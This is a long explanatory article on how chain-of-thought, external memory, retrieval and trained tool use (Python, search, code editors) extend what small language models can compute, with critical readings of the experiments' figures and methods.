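
A model can do more computation by writing more before it answers, even without an interpreter. In a single pass, a 32-layer model can do many operations in parallel, but not thousands that each depend on the one before.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) compare transformers with circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates in which each waits for the one before. They prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can compute in one pass only what circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can compute. On long inputs, such circuits can't compute whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones.

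Writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, lifts this limit. Li, Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate a circuit by writing one token per gate. Suppose the circuit inverts the first input, then combines the result with the second input through an AND gate. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the model first writes 1, the inverse of 0. On the next pass, it reads that 1 and the second input, which is also 1, and writes 1. Because the model reads each result back as input, it can use all its layers again for the next gate.

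To test this, they trained small transformers to work out the combined effect of a long series of shuffles of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the level of chance. Models that wrote down the arrangement after each shuffle learned the task. Giving the other models these arrangements as extra training labels, without letting them write anything down, did not raise their accuracy to the same level, so the benefit came from writing the steps down and not just from more informative training. Across the tasks that need many steps in sequence, networks with few layers gained most, which is encouraging for small models because they tend to have fewer layers.

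The theorem has two weaknesses as evidence about a particular small model. It allows a different network for each input length, and it stores the circuit's wiring in the network's position encodings, the numbers that mark each token's position, so a bigger circuit needs more parameters. The shuffling task is provably impossible without written steps if the numerical precision is fixed and the series is long enough. If precision can grow with input length, the impossibility depends on a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory.

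In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) use the same network for inputs of every length and ask how its power grows with the number of steps.

| Steps written for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | Little more. It still can't tell whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets |
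| Proportional to n | Every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, such as tracking shuffles |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of n |

The impossibility in the second row also depends on a standard conjecture. In the construction behind the last two rows, each written token simulates one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The construction requires an idealised form of attention, a slightly modified architecture and numerical precision that increases with the length of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal add that so many passes through a large transformer would probably be intractable in practice. A small model needs the same number of passes, though each takes less computation.

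The proofs also set an upper limit. A transformer that generates a long chain of t tokens can do no more than a computer running for roughly t² steps, so a user who pays for ten times as many tokens gets at most about a hundred times as much computation.

### Adding external memory

A written chain of thought still has to fit in the context window. A model with a finite window can receive only finitely many different inputs, so if it always gives the same output for the same input, a very large table could replace it. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removes this restriction by adding a memory that software reads and writes. With this memory, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a large model with 540 billion parameters, can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program supplied as data.

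The simulated machine has 15 states, called A to O, and a tape of zeros and ones. In state A, if the current cell contains 0, the machine leaves it unchanged, moves one cell to the right and switches to state B. If the cell contains 1, it also moves right but stays in state A. Schuurmans wrote a prompt for each state that gives one outcome as the default and the other as an if-then rule. The software inserts the current symbol into the prompt, and the model returns the outcome that applies. The software then uses simple pattern matching to extract the changes from the output, updates the memory and loads the next prompt.

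Every step of every program uses one of only 29 prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29 and got the correct output each time, so the simulation is correct however long it runs.

The pattern matching performs part of the computation, as Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) acknowledge in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. Their own proof does not use it. They show that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applies all 2,027 rules of another universal system under a single instruction prompt. The model reads from the front of a long string and adds its output to the end, so the string serves as the memory. This still requires a loop that moves the model's context window along a string of unlimited length, which is not how people normally run language models.

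A universal system can run any program it is given. With unlimited memory, even the chip in a washing machine would be universal, but it does only what somebody has programmed it to do. In Schuurmans's experiment, the model evaluates one if-statement at a time, and the program comes from outside. A universal toolchain could run a program that finds flaws in software if somebody supplied one, but the proof gives no reason to think that the model could write that program itself.

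### From possible to reliable

These proofs mainly show what a system can compute in principle, not what it does reliably. Apart from the theorem about imperfect checkers, they assume correct queries, correct tools and a controller (the model or scaffold that decides what the system does next) that makes no mistakes. Schuurmans could test this assumption because he knew every prompt the model would receive. A research agent gets a new prompt at every step, often containing unchecked web text, so there is no complete list to test.

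Errors compound over a chain of lookups, as they do in a long calculation. Suppose a model writes the right query 90% of the time, the search returns the right text 95% of the time, and the model uses that text correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the system gets five lookups in a row right only 35% of the time. Houliston and colleagues set all three rates at 100% in their proof.

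Schuurmans acknowledges that his setup was fragile. Some of the large models he tried failed, and the prompts had to be very compact. He never got reliable results from if-then-else rules, so he rewrote them all as simpler if-then rules. He expected better models to reduce these problems, and Gemini's success with 2,027 rules less than two years later suggests that they did, though neither result involved a small model.

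In Lin and Xu's experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model with Python solved 82% of the hard maths problems at least once in 256 attempts, but its average success rate on a single attempt was 51%. Someone who asks once and trusts the answer gets the lower rate, while someone who can test each attempt automatically, for example with a program that checks proofs, can get close to the higher one by running more attempts.

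None of these theorems shows that training will give a particular small model the behaviour it needs. Houliston and colleagues call a task learnable if suitable weights exist, however hard they are to find, and their own models used the general method only when the database was large enough. One way around this is to give the model less to do. In Schuurmans's system, a short loop of ordinary code manages the memory, fetches the next prompt and stops the run, while the model makes one small choice at a time. A small model could probably make such choices more reliably than it could produce a whole plan, but the person who writes the prompts then has to supply the plan.

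## Experiments on whether small models use what they retrieve

The proof about database lookup assumes that a model copies a retrieved fact correctly. The first well-known tests of this on real text used models trained to read retrieved passages and had good results. Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Language Models by Retrieving from Trillions of Tokens*, built RETRO, which fetches similar passages from a database of 2 trillion tokens as it writes. It predicted the text of the Pile, a large mixed collection, about as well as GPT-3, which has 25 times as many parameters. The benefit did not shrink as models grew to 7 billion parameters. Some test text also appeared in the database, but Borgeaud and colleagues attribute only a modest part of the gain to this.

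*Atlas* (2022) describes a model with 11 billion parameters, slightly too many to count as small here. After training on 64 example questions, it did better on two question-answering tests than PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The comparison favoured Atlas, because PaLM only had examples in its prompt. With 15 examples and 50 retrieved passages per question, Atlas scored 38.7% on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

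Most developers now use a cheaper method, adding retrieval to a model after pre-training, for instance by pasting passages into its prompt. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant approach. Such a model may never have been trained to tell a useful passage from a useless one.

### Pandey's experiment

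*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) tested this approach on five models from 2024: SmolLM2 (360 million parameters), Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Half of the 1,000 questions came from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA, where most questions require combining two facts. The search corpus contained 500,000 passages of 100 words each, about 2% of English Wikipedia.

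Pandey compared four conditions: no retrieval, keyword search, dense search (which compares texts by meaning) and an "oracle". For 756 of the questions, some passage in the corpus contained the answer as a string of text. In the oracle condition, the model was given such a passage, so failed searches could not explain its wrong answers. Pandey also divided each model's questions into known ones, which it answered correctly without retrieval, and unknown ones, which it did not.

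| Correct answers on the 756 questions | 360M | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, dense search | 0% | 4.6% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unknown, oracle passage | 0% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| Known, dense search | 0% | 36.0% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| Known, oracle passage | 0% | 43.0% | 54.4% | 58.4% |

With a passage containing the answer string, the 7B model answered only 14.6% of the questions it couldn't answer alone. The same kind of passage cost it 41.6% of the answers it already had right. (The 360M model knew only 11 answers, so its last two rows mean little.)

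Whether retrieval helps overall depends on how much the model knew to begin with:

net change = (share unknown × gain on unknown) − (share known × loss on known)

For the 7B model with oracle passages, this gives 0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6, a gain of 4.2 points. With dense search, it gives a loss of 3.0 points.

These figures mix two sets of questions. The 18.5% known share comes from all 1,000 questions, while the gains and losses come from the 756. The percentages and confidence intervals for the 756 are consistent with a split of 166 known and 590 unknown questions, a known share of 22%. Retrieval looks even less useful on those counts, with oracle passages gaining the model 86 answers and losing it 69, a net gain of 2.2 points, and dense search producing a net loss of 5.0 points.

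### What the passages contained

A passage can contain the answer string without answering the question. Pandey's sample included about one Wikipedia article in 50, so the obvious article was missing for most questions. Yet 75.6% of the questions had a passage containing the answer string. Some facts appear in several articles, but many of these matches were probably accidental. For example, one question was which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, and "Denmark" appears in many passages that have nothing to do with Jutland. For HotpotQA, even a relevant passage may contain only one of the two facts needed to answer the question.

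So some of the failures may be correct replies. When asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, the 3B model replied that it could not tell from the context. Pandey counts this as a failure, but it's the right reply if the passage mentions Andrew Lloyd Webber in some other connection. Such refusals make up 24% of the 7B model's failures. Pandey acknowledges that some matches may be incidental, and reports that leaving out the lowest-scoring 15% of oracle passages changed the results by at most one point. That check would miss the problem if much more than 15% of the passages were incidental matches.

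Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define what an oracle passage should provide. A context is sufficient if someone could give a plausible answer to the question from the information in it. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The team had people label 115 pairs of questions and contexts, and compared the labels with a simple check for whether the context contained the answer string. The two agreed 81% of the time, and 13% of the contexts that contained the string were insufficient. That rate is too low to explain Pandey's result, but it could be higher for passages from a random 2% of Wikipedia, because the contexts in *Sufficient Context* were deliberately full of related material.

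The best evidence that the passages were at fault comes from an experiment with two of the same models, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave both models the "gold" passage that comes with each question in Natural Questions. The 3B model answered 80.9% of the questions correctly, and the 7B model answered 82.4%.

Scoring explains part of the difference. Amiraz and colleagues accepted any reply that contained the correct answer, while Pandey required the reply to match it exactly, apart from capitals, punctuation and articles. Under Pandey's rule, a full sentence correctly stating that the Eiffel Tower was built between 1887 and 1889 counts as wrong, because the expected answer is "1889". Pandey estimates that accepting such replies would raise the 7B model's score from 14.6% to about 21%.

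Amiraz and colleagues also did not separate questions the models could already answer from those they could not. But if the 7B model had already known half the answers and kept them all, it would still have answered about 65% of the rest correctly. Most of the difference must therefore come from the passages or another part of the set-up, such as the prompt.

The scoring rule also makes the losses on known questions look larger. A question counted as known only if the model's first reply matched the expected answer exactly. The same answer can then count as lost if the model, given a passage and told to use it, writes a full sentence. Pandey does not report how many of the lost answers still appeared within a longer reply.

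The four smaller models also ran with their weights compressed to 4 bits. To check whether compression mattered, Pandey ran Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits on 200 questions, and its score fell from 24.0% without retrieval to 17.5% with dense search. Ordinary search can therefore lower scores even without compression. But Pandey did not run the oracle condition at 16 bits, so compression could still have contributed to the 14.6%.

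The corpus was also so small that ordinary search had little chance of helping. For about three-quarters of the questions, none of the top five dense results contained the answer string. (Pandey's overall hit rate is lower, at 16.3%, because it averages in a third set of questions for which search found nothing.) The 3B model still did badly when Pandey told it to use the context only if it helped. In a pilot with 200 questions, it scored 12.5% with that instruction, 12.0% with an instruction to rely on the context, and 19.5% with no passages. So the study is good evidence that useless passages harm small models, but much weaker evidence that small models can't use good ones.

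### Distracting passages

Some useless passages do more harm than others. Amiraz and colleagues measure this by giving a model a question and a passage that doesn't contain the answer. They tell it to answer from the passage or write "NO-RESPONSE" if it can't. The passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway. They call a passage hard if this probability is above 80% and weak if it is below 20%.

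One question asks which film has the song "On the Road Again". The gold passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. For the experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a hard distractor saying that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. With both passages in the prompt, Falcon 3 3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions with the gold passage alone and with a hard distractor added.

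| Model | Gold passage only | With a hard distractor | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 80.9% | 69.4% | 11.5 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5% | 67.1% | 11.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6% | 71.5% | 11.1 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1% | 73.3% | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.4% | 73.7% | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 73.9% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | 75.2% | 5.9 |

When given only the gold passage, a 3B model does as well as a 70B one. When a distractor is added, the smallest models lose about twice as much accuracy as the largest, but they still answer about 70% of the questions correctly. The models also tend to be misled by the same distractors, so having a second small model check the first would catch fewer of these errors than it would if the models' errors were independent.

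Better search can still return misleading passages. A search engine ranks passages by how closely they seem to match the question, so the irrelevant ones near the top tend to be the most misleading. When Amiraz and colleagues added a second model to reorder the results, the irrelevant passages that remained near the top were more distracting than before.

Training small models with distracting passages makes their answers considerably more accurate. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained on 800 questions from Natural Questions, each with five passages chosen to be as distracting as possible. In half of the cases, one of the five passages contained the answer, and in the rest none did. On WebQA, a test the models had not trained on, accuracy rose from 41.9% to 49.7% for the smaller model and from 40.6% to 51.0% for the larger.

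The gains were biggest on questions where no passage contained the answer. On such questions in TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, accuracy rose from 39.8% to 68.9% for the 8B model and from 38.0% to 54.1% for the 3B model. Since the answers were not in the passages, they must have come from the models' weights. Training on eight hundred questions can't have taught the models that much trivia, so it mostly taught them to stop letting irrelevant text override what they had already learned.

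Training a model to abstain when it can't answer correctly is harder. Joren and colleagues trained models on examples in which the target answer was "I don't know". The models often gave more correct answers afterwards, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Retrieval also made large models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of the questions without retrieval and 52% with it, although many of the retrieved contexts were insufficient to answer the question.

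### Training a model to look facts up

Developers can make a model depend on lookup from the start instead of correcting it once it is finished. Zhao and colleagues did this with models they call limited-memory language models. GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned from these to mark the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For example, in the annotated version of "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", a lookup for Napoleon's birth date and the value the database returns appear just before the date.

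Zhao and colleagues then trained the new models, which had up to 382 million parameters, on this text. Training usually adjusts the weights to make each next token more probable, but they did not do this for the tokens that the database returned. The models were therefore trained to write lookups and continue from the results, but not to memorise the returned values. The finished database contained 54.6 million facts.

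FactScore measured the share of claims in the models' generated biographies that a trusted source supports. T-REx had the models complete factual statements, and PopQA had them answer questions about little-known subjects.

| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 382M, ordinary training | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| 382M, trained to look facts up | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| The same model with the database switched off | 12.8 | 38.5 | not given |
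| Llama 2 7B, no lookup | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no lookup | 40.3 | 67.3 | 29.4 |

The small model came close to Llama 2 7B on the first two tests and far exceeded it on PopQA. The Llama models had to answer from memory, so the table doesn't show that the small model would score higher if both had the database. With the database off, the small model did worse than its ordinary twin, so the facts were outside its weights. Its scores on general language tests were about the same as the twin's.

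These models can fail by writing a query that doesn't match the database's wording. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes the written query. When the model outputs a special marker, the software uses the numbers in the model's last layer at that point as the query, finds the closest stored fact and inserts its text. The model then continues the sentence.

A version with 360 million parameters scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified with its database and 0.5% without it. An ordinary model trained on the same text scored 1.3%. According to Feldman and colleagues, 21.7% is about the same as GPT-4o mini's score on the public leaderboard and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but the benchmark is designed to test recall from memory.

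Most of the model's errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong fact, and some came from not looking anything up. It rarely misused a fact it had retrieved. Forcing it to look something up before answering raised scores by up to 9.3 points, so it still often failed to recognise when it needed to.

Larger models processed the documents in advance. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the facts in a first set, and two smaller models trained on those examples processed the rest. The database therefore returns a short phrase such as a date, and the 360M model never has to find it in a long passage. The tests also mostly cover single facts of the kind found in Wikipedia. Both projects come from Cornell University and share several authors, so the second is not an independent replication of the first.

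### Passage quality, training and size

Pandey suggests that retrieval doesn't work at all below about 1 billion parameters, because the 360M model scored zero in every condition with passages. But when Zhao and colleagues put four Wikipedia articles in front of each statement in T-REx, the score of an ordinary GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters rose from 28.4% to 75.8% without any special training. The test was easy, because the statements come word for word from Wikipedia and the model only had to find the matching sentence and copy its ending. How well the model used the text therefore depended heavily on how directly the text gave the answer.

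Training matters as well. Feldman and colleagues used the same 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 design as the model that scored zero in Pandey's test. The tests and the form of the retrieved text differ, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of format, but it does rule out parameter count as the reason Pandey's model failed.

Other studies find that smaller models gain more from retrieval. In *M4-RAG* (2025), which tests models on questions about images, retrieval raised Gemma 3 4B's score from 59.2% to 65.0% but lowered Gemma 3 27B's from 74.3% to 72.6%. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (2026) reports a similar pattern when models sort messages into seven categories of risk. The smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano (whose size OpenAI has not published), gained the most, while retrieval sometimes led larger models to change a correct answer to a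 wrong one. In *RAGing Against Misogyny* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Llama sometimes gained more than the 8-billion-parameter version.

Pandey's formula explains how this can happen. A model that gets few answers right without retrieval has few correct answers to lose, so retrieval can help it overall even if it uses the passages less well than a large model would. The 27B model had more correct answers to lose, and the retrieved material was often less reliable than its unaided answers.

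Whether retrieval helps a small model therefore depends mainly on whether the retrieved text answers the question. Training is the second most important factor, since it can teach the model to ignore distractions or to rely on lookup. Size matters least once the right passage is in the prompt, at least for short factual questions and models of 3 billion parameters or more. It probably matters more for finding that passage. Researchers supplied the passage in the tests with gold passages, but an agent like the ones Kang and colleagues trained has to write its own queries, and a bad query can return the kind of text that distracts small models most.

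## Experiments that train small models to use code and search

The first tool-using systems needed little or no training to write their own queries and programs. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) showed Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, a few worked examples and had Python run the programs it wrote. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, Codex with Python scored 15 points higher than PaLM 540B reasoning in text. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model of 6.7 billion parameters teach itself when to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools, starting from a handful of demonstrations of each. Later systems trained on longer records of tool use and then added reinforcement learning. *UnifiedPlayers* (2026) summarises this history.

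### Copying a larger model's tool use

Kang and colleagues, who posed the Apple question, used distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Their teacher was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with 32 billion parameters. It attempted 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2,000 competition problems from a dataset called MATH, once each, with a Wikipedia search and a Python interpreter. They kept the trajectories (full records of thoughts, actions and returned results) that ended in the right answer, about 2,000 in all. Four students, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, learned from these by minimising

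loss = −Σₜ log p(thoughtₜ, actionₜ | question, all steps before t)

Returned results appear only to the right of the bar. The student receives them as context but isn't trained to predict them, because the search engine or interpreter will supply them when the student is in use. The Cornell researchers likewise didn't train their model to predict database values.

For comparison, Kang and colleagues trained the same students on the teacher's text-only solutions. They tested all the models on four sets of maths problems and four sets of factual questions that each require two or three facts. Averaged over all eight sets, each student with tools roughly matched the next size up without them. The 0.5B student with tools scored 21.9%, against 21.2% for the 1.5B text-only model. The 1.5B student scored 30.5%, against 27.7% for the 3B text-only model, and the 3B student scored 36.6%, against 33.5%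 for the 7B text-only model. The 7B student scored 42.6%, against 39.5% for the 32B teacher without tools.

The average hides a difference between the two kinds of test, which shows up when the scores are split.

| Student with tools | Facts | Facts, next size up without tools | Maths | Maths, next size up without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.6% | 16.5% | 20.3% | 26.1% |
| 1.5B | 30.5% | 23.2% | 30.6% | 32.3% |
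| 3B | 36.2% | 27.9% | 37.1% | 39.2% |
| 7B | 43.6% | 35.8% | 41.8% | 43.3% |

The whole lead comes from the factual tests, where the larger models could not look anything up. In maths, every student scored below the next size up, despite some help from the scaffold, which filtered and voted on eight candidate actions at each step while the larger models answered once. Tools raised maths scores by only 3 to 5 points over a text-only student of the same size.

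The comparison is fairer if the larger model can read Wikipedia too. Kang and colleagues also trained text-only students that received retrieved passages once, before they began to write. The 7B version scored 29.3% on the factual tests, well below the 3B student that searched as it worked. The 0.5B student that searched only about matched the 1.5B text-only version, at 23.6% and 23.8% respectively. Searching repeatedly probably helps because the second query in a chain often depends on the answer to the first. When the 32B teacher also had tools, it averaged 46.0%, ahead of every student.

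### When tools lower the score

Most of these small models did worse with tools when they had not been trained to use them. When Kang and colleagues described the tools in the prompt, the 3B model's average score fell from 29.2% to 21.2%, the 1.5B model's from 20.3% to 7.9% and the 0.5B model's from 11.0% to 1.8%. The models often wrote code that was wrong or that the scaffold could not parse. Only the 7B model improved, from 33.2% to 36.5%.

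Tools raised the teacher's HotpotQA score from 36.8% to 56.4% and its scores on three of the four maths tests by 2 to 8 points, but lowered its score on MATH500, a test of 500 problems from MATH, from 79.2% to 69.2%. Kang and colleagues noticed that the teacher tended to begin text-only solutions with a plan, such as what it needed to identify first, but went straight to calculating when it worked as an agent with tools. So they took the first step of a text-only solution and had the agent continue from there. On the harder training problems, this raised the agent's accuracy from 58.4% to 67.1%, still below the 71.1% the teacher reached with text alone.

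Students trained on these improved trajectories did better on the hardest maths problems but searched less. One question required identifying the founder of geometry, that person's city and the city's founder. A student trained with the planning step wrote, without searching, that the founder of geometry was Euclid, while one trained without the step looked the founder up. A habit that helps with maths can therefore encourage a small model to rely on its memory, which is less reliable than search.

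A newer and much stronger model had similar trouble. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offered Python to Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons at length in text before answering. Its score on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, fell from 54.3% to 50.3%, although it made only about seven calls per hundred attempts. Some of that drop could be chance, but a related model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, fell from 66% to 58% while making almost no calls. Merely offering the tool seems to have disrupted the models' reasoning. The paper doesn't report which part of the prompt was responsible.

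When the 30B model did call Python, it often did so too late. In one problem, it had to count the different necklaces of 16 red and blue beads that have no three neighbouring beads of the same colour, treating rotated and flipped copies as one. The model worked through the problem in text and got 75.625 necklaces, which can't be right. It then ran a single program based on the same faulty assumptions. The program used whole-number division, which dropped the fraction, so the model answered 75 instead of the correct 88.

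### Training a 4B model to compute as it reasons

Cheng and colleagues trained models to run code in the middle of their reasoning, a skill called tool-integrated reasoning. They first used supervised training, in which the models imitate a teacher's trajectories, and then reinforcement learning, in which the models learn from their own attempts.

Cheng and colleagues first had to choose a teacher model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2.7 had almost the same scores but used Python differently. gpt-oss-120b used it on nearly every problem, in programs that averaged 137 tokens and built on the results of earlier ones. MiniMax-M2.7 used it on two-thirds of the problems and wrote self-contained programs averaging 325 tokens. The researchers trained one copy of the 4B model on 16,000 trajectories from each teacher. The copy trained on gpt-oss-120b's trajectories was more accurate. It made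 29 calls per problem, compared with about one for the other copy, and used roughly half as many tokens.

Short programs suit a small model because each one gives it fewer chances to make a mistake. If a model got one token in a thousand wrong, a 137-token program would be free of mistakes 87% of the time and a 325-token program 72% of the time. Twenty-nine short programs contain more code than one long one, so mistakes will still happen, but a crash shows up at once and leaves only a few lines to fix. The model also needs less of a plan, because it can compute a small case and use the result to choose what to try next. The interpreter keeps variables between calls, so the model doesn't have to rewrite the same definitions.

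So the teacher model with the best scores doesn't necessarily train the best student. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the same problem in text-only training, where small students can learn more from a weaker model's short reasoning than from a frontier model's long reasoning.

The choice of training problems also mattered. Cheng and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b on each candidate problem several times with Python and several times without, and kept the problems where Python clearly helped. On the 2025 problems from HMMT, a student mathematics tournament, the 4B model with Python scored 58.3% before training, 69.6% after training on randomly chosen problems and 75.0% after training on the selected ones.

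But training only on tool trajectories damaged the model's ability to work without tools. Its text-only score on BeyondAIME fell from 54.3% to 34.1%, and 44% of its attempts ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. With no interpreter, it wrote Python anyway, made up the output and reasoned from that. In one attempt it repeated almost the same line more than 1,500 times, until it hit the limit of 81,920 tokens. Mixing text-only solutions into the training data raised the score to 49.0%. Dropping trajectories longer than 16,000 tokens then improved the HMMT score with Python from 78.3% to 82.5%, apparently because the student had been copying the length of the teacher's solutions as well as their method.

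Supervised training before reinforcement learning can also stop too early or too late. At first, a student imitates the form of tool use without using tools effectively. One early version called a function by the wrong name, got an error, imported the library again and repeated the same call, continuing this way for more than 80 calls. With more training, the student's calls begin to help, but later it also starts to copy the teacher's quirks. Cheng and colleagues started reinforcement learning on the 30B model after one, eight and sixteen passes through the supervised data. Reinforcement learning worked when it started after eight passes but collapsed when it started after one or sixteen.

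In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem eight times and a checker gives 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the text of each attempt more or less probable according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Easy problems are therefore useless for this stage, so Cheng and colleagues collected 4,325 hard ones, leaving out any that a large DeepSeek model solved at least six times in eight. The model trained on each problem both with Python and without. It received no extra reward for calling Python, since a bonus might have taught it to make pointless calls,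 and hard enough problems already encourage it to use Python.

The table compares the 4B model, before and after training, with two much larger models. AIME is a US high-school competition, and the last two tests use olympiad-level problems.

| Test | 4B before training, text only | 4B after training, text only | 4B after training, with Python | Qwen3-235B, text only | gpt-oss-120b (the teacher), with Python |
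|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 82.5% | 79.2% | 96.7% | not given | 99.2% |
| HMMT 2025 | 68.8% | 71.3% | 86.7% | 88.8% | 92.5% |
| BeyondAIME | 54.3% | 58.5% | 71.3% | 71.8% | not given |
| IMOAnswerBench | 57.0% | 61.0% | 68.9% | 73.8% | 77.3% |
| APEX 2025 | 2.8% | 5.6% | 13.9% | not given | not given |

The model already scored 82.5% without tools or further training, so the headline figure of 96.7% is a gain of about 14 points. Comparing the two columns after training isolates the effect of Python, because both use the same weights. Python adds about 8 to 18 points. With it, the 4-billion-parameter model came within about two points on HMMT and BeyondAIME of a model with 235 billion total and 22 billion active parameters that worked in text. It also scored higher than gpt-oss-20b with Python on all five tests. These gains in maths are much larger than those Kang and colleagues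 found, probably because the starting model was far stronger and was then trained on its own attempts.

The 2025 competitions took place before Cheng and colleagues trained their models, and the base model's training data could have included some of the problems. That would inflate the scores in all three 4B columns, but it wouldn't obviously explain the gap between scores with and without Python.

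### Repairing code through an editor

In *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models*, Rainone, Bakker and Memisevic (2025), working at the chip company Qualcomm, did without the large teacher that both of these projects needed. They trained Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to repair short Python programs. The model writes no reasoning. It receives the program with numbered lines and any error message, then issues one editing command per turn for up to ten turns. For example, it might replace "ronge" with "range" in line 3. The editor makes the change, runs the program against its tests and returns the result. Other commands add, delete or replace a line, or end the session.

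To create the demonstrations, a script damaged correct programs up to five times each, for example by deleting a line or adding a typo. Reversing these changes repaired the program, so the correct command was known at every step. This produced 35,223 demonstrations without needing a larger model or a human expert to solve anything. The model then trained with reinforcement learning on more realistic faults, in incorrect programs written by Llama 3.1 8B. It earned a point when a command made all the tests pass, and lost half a point for a malformed command or for failing to stop once the program worked.

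| Share of 1,317 programs repaired on one attempt | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing commands, after training | 7.8% | 13.8% | 21.7% |
| Written reasoning, after training on worked solutions | 0.2% | 1.4% | 23.3% |
| Direct answer, no training | 1.3% | 6.9% | 33.4% |

The editor multiplied the 1B model's success rate by six and doubled the 3B model's. This is partly because each command takes only a few tokens, which leaves the model less to get right at each turn, and because the editor keeps track of the program. When trained on written reasoning instead, the two models often got stuck repeating sentences or printing line numbers.

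The title claims more than this comparison supports. The models with the editor had trained on code repair, could see test results as they worked and had up to ten attempts. The models that reasoned in text had trained on general reasoning problems, without reinforcement learning, and had to write a finished program in one attempt. Rainone and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from replacing thought with tool use and how much came from training and feedback.

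At 8 billion parameters the result reversed, and the model repaired a third fewer programs with the editor than without it. Rainone and colleagues suggest that a model of this size can use what it learned in pre-training better when it writes the whole answer at once. But their 8B model, unlike the other two, had already been trained to follow instructions, so size may not be the only cause. Even with an editor and special training, the 3B model repaired fewer than half as many programs as the 8B model did with neither.

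### Which problems gain

Tools help most where a small model can set up the right calculation but can't carry it out reliably. On GSM-Hard, which consists of word problems with large numbers, Kang and colleagues' 3B student model scored 65.4% with tools and 56.8% without. On MATH500, which depends less on heavy arithmetic, it scored 60.2% with tools and 61.8% without.

Enumeration gains even more, as the proof about code execution would suggest. After training, the 30B model solved the necklace problem in short steps. It used a standard theorem: the number of different necklaces equals the average number of colourings that each rotation or flip leaves unchanged. There are 16 rotations (counting the one that moves nothing) and 16 flips. Python counted 2,272 unchanged colourings for the rotations and 544 for the flips, so the number of necklaces is (2,272 + 544) ÷ 32 = 88. The model then had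 Python list all 2,206 permitted colourings and group the equivalent ones, which also gave 88. This checked the first answer by a different method, whereas the untrained model's program had repeated its own mistake.

The code often does more than arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues had another model sort the 30B model's successful solutions by what the code was for, and exploring examples and searching through possibilities came up more often than plain calculation. In one solution, the model had to choose 60 numbers in a ring to make the sum of five of them as large as possible, subject to limits on the others. It translated the conditions into a few lines of code and passed them to a standard optimisation program, which returned 15. The model needed some skill to translate the problem, but existing software did the search for the best numbers.

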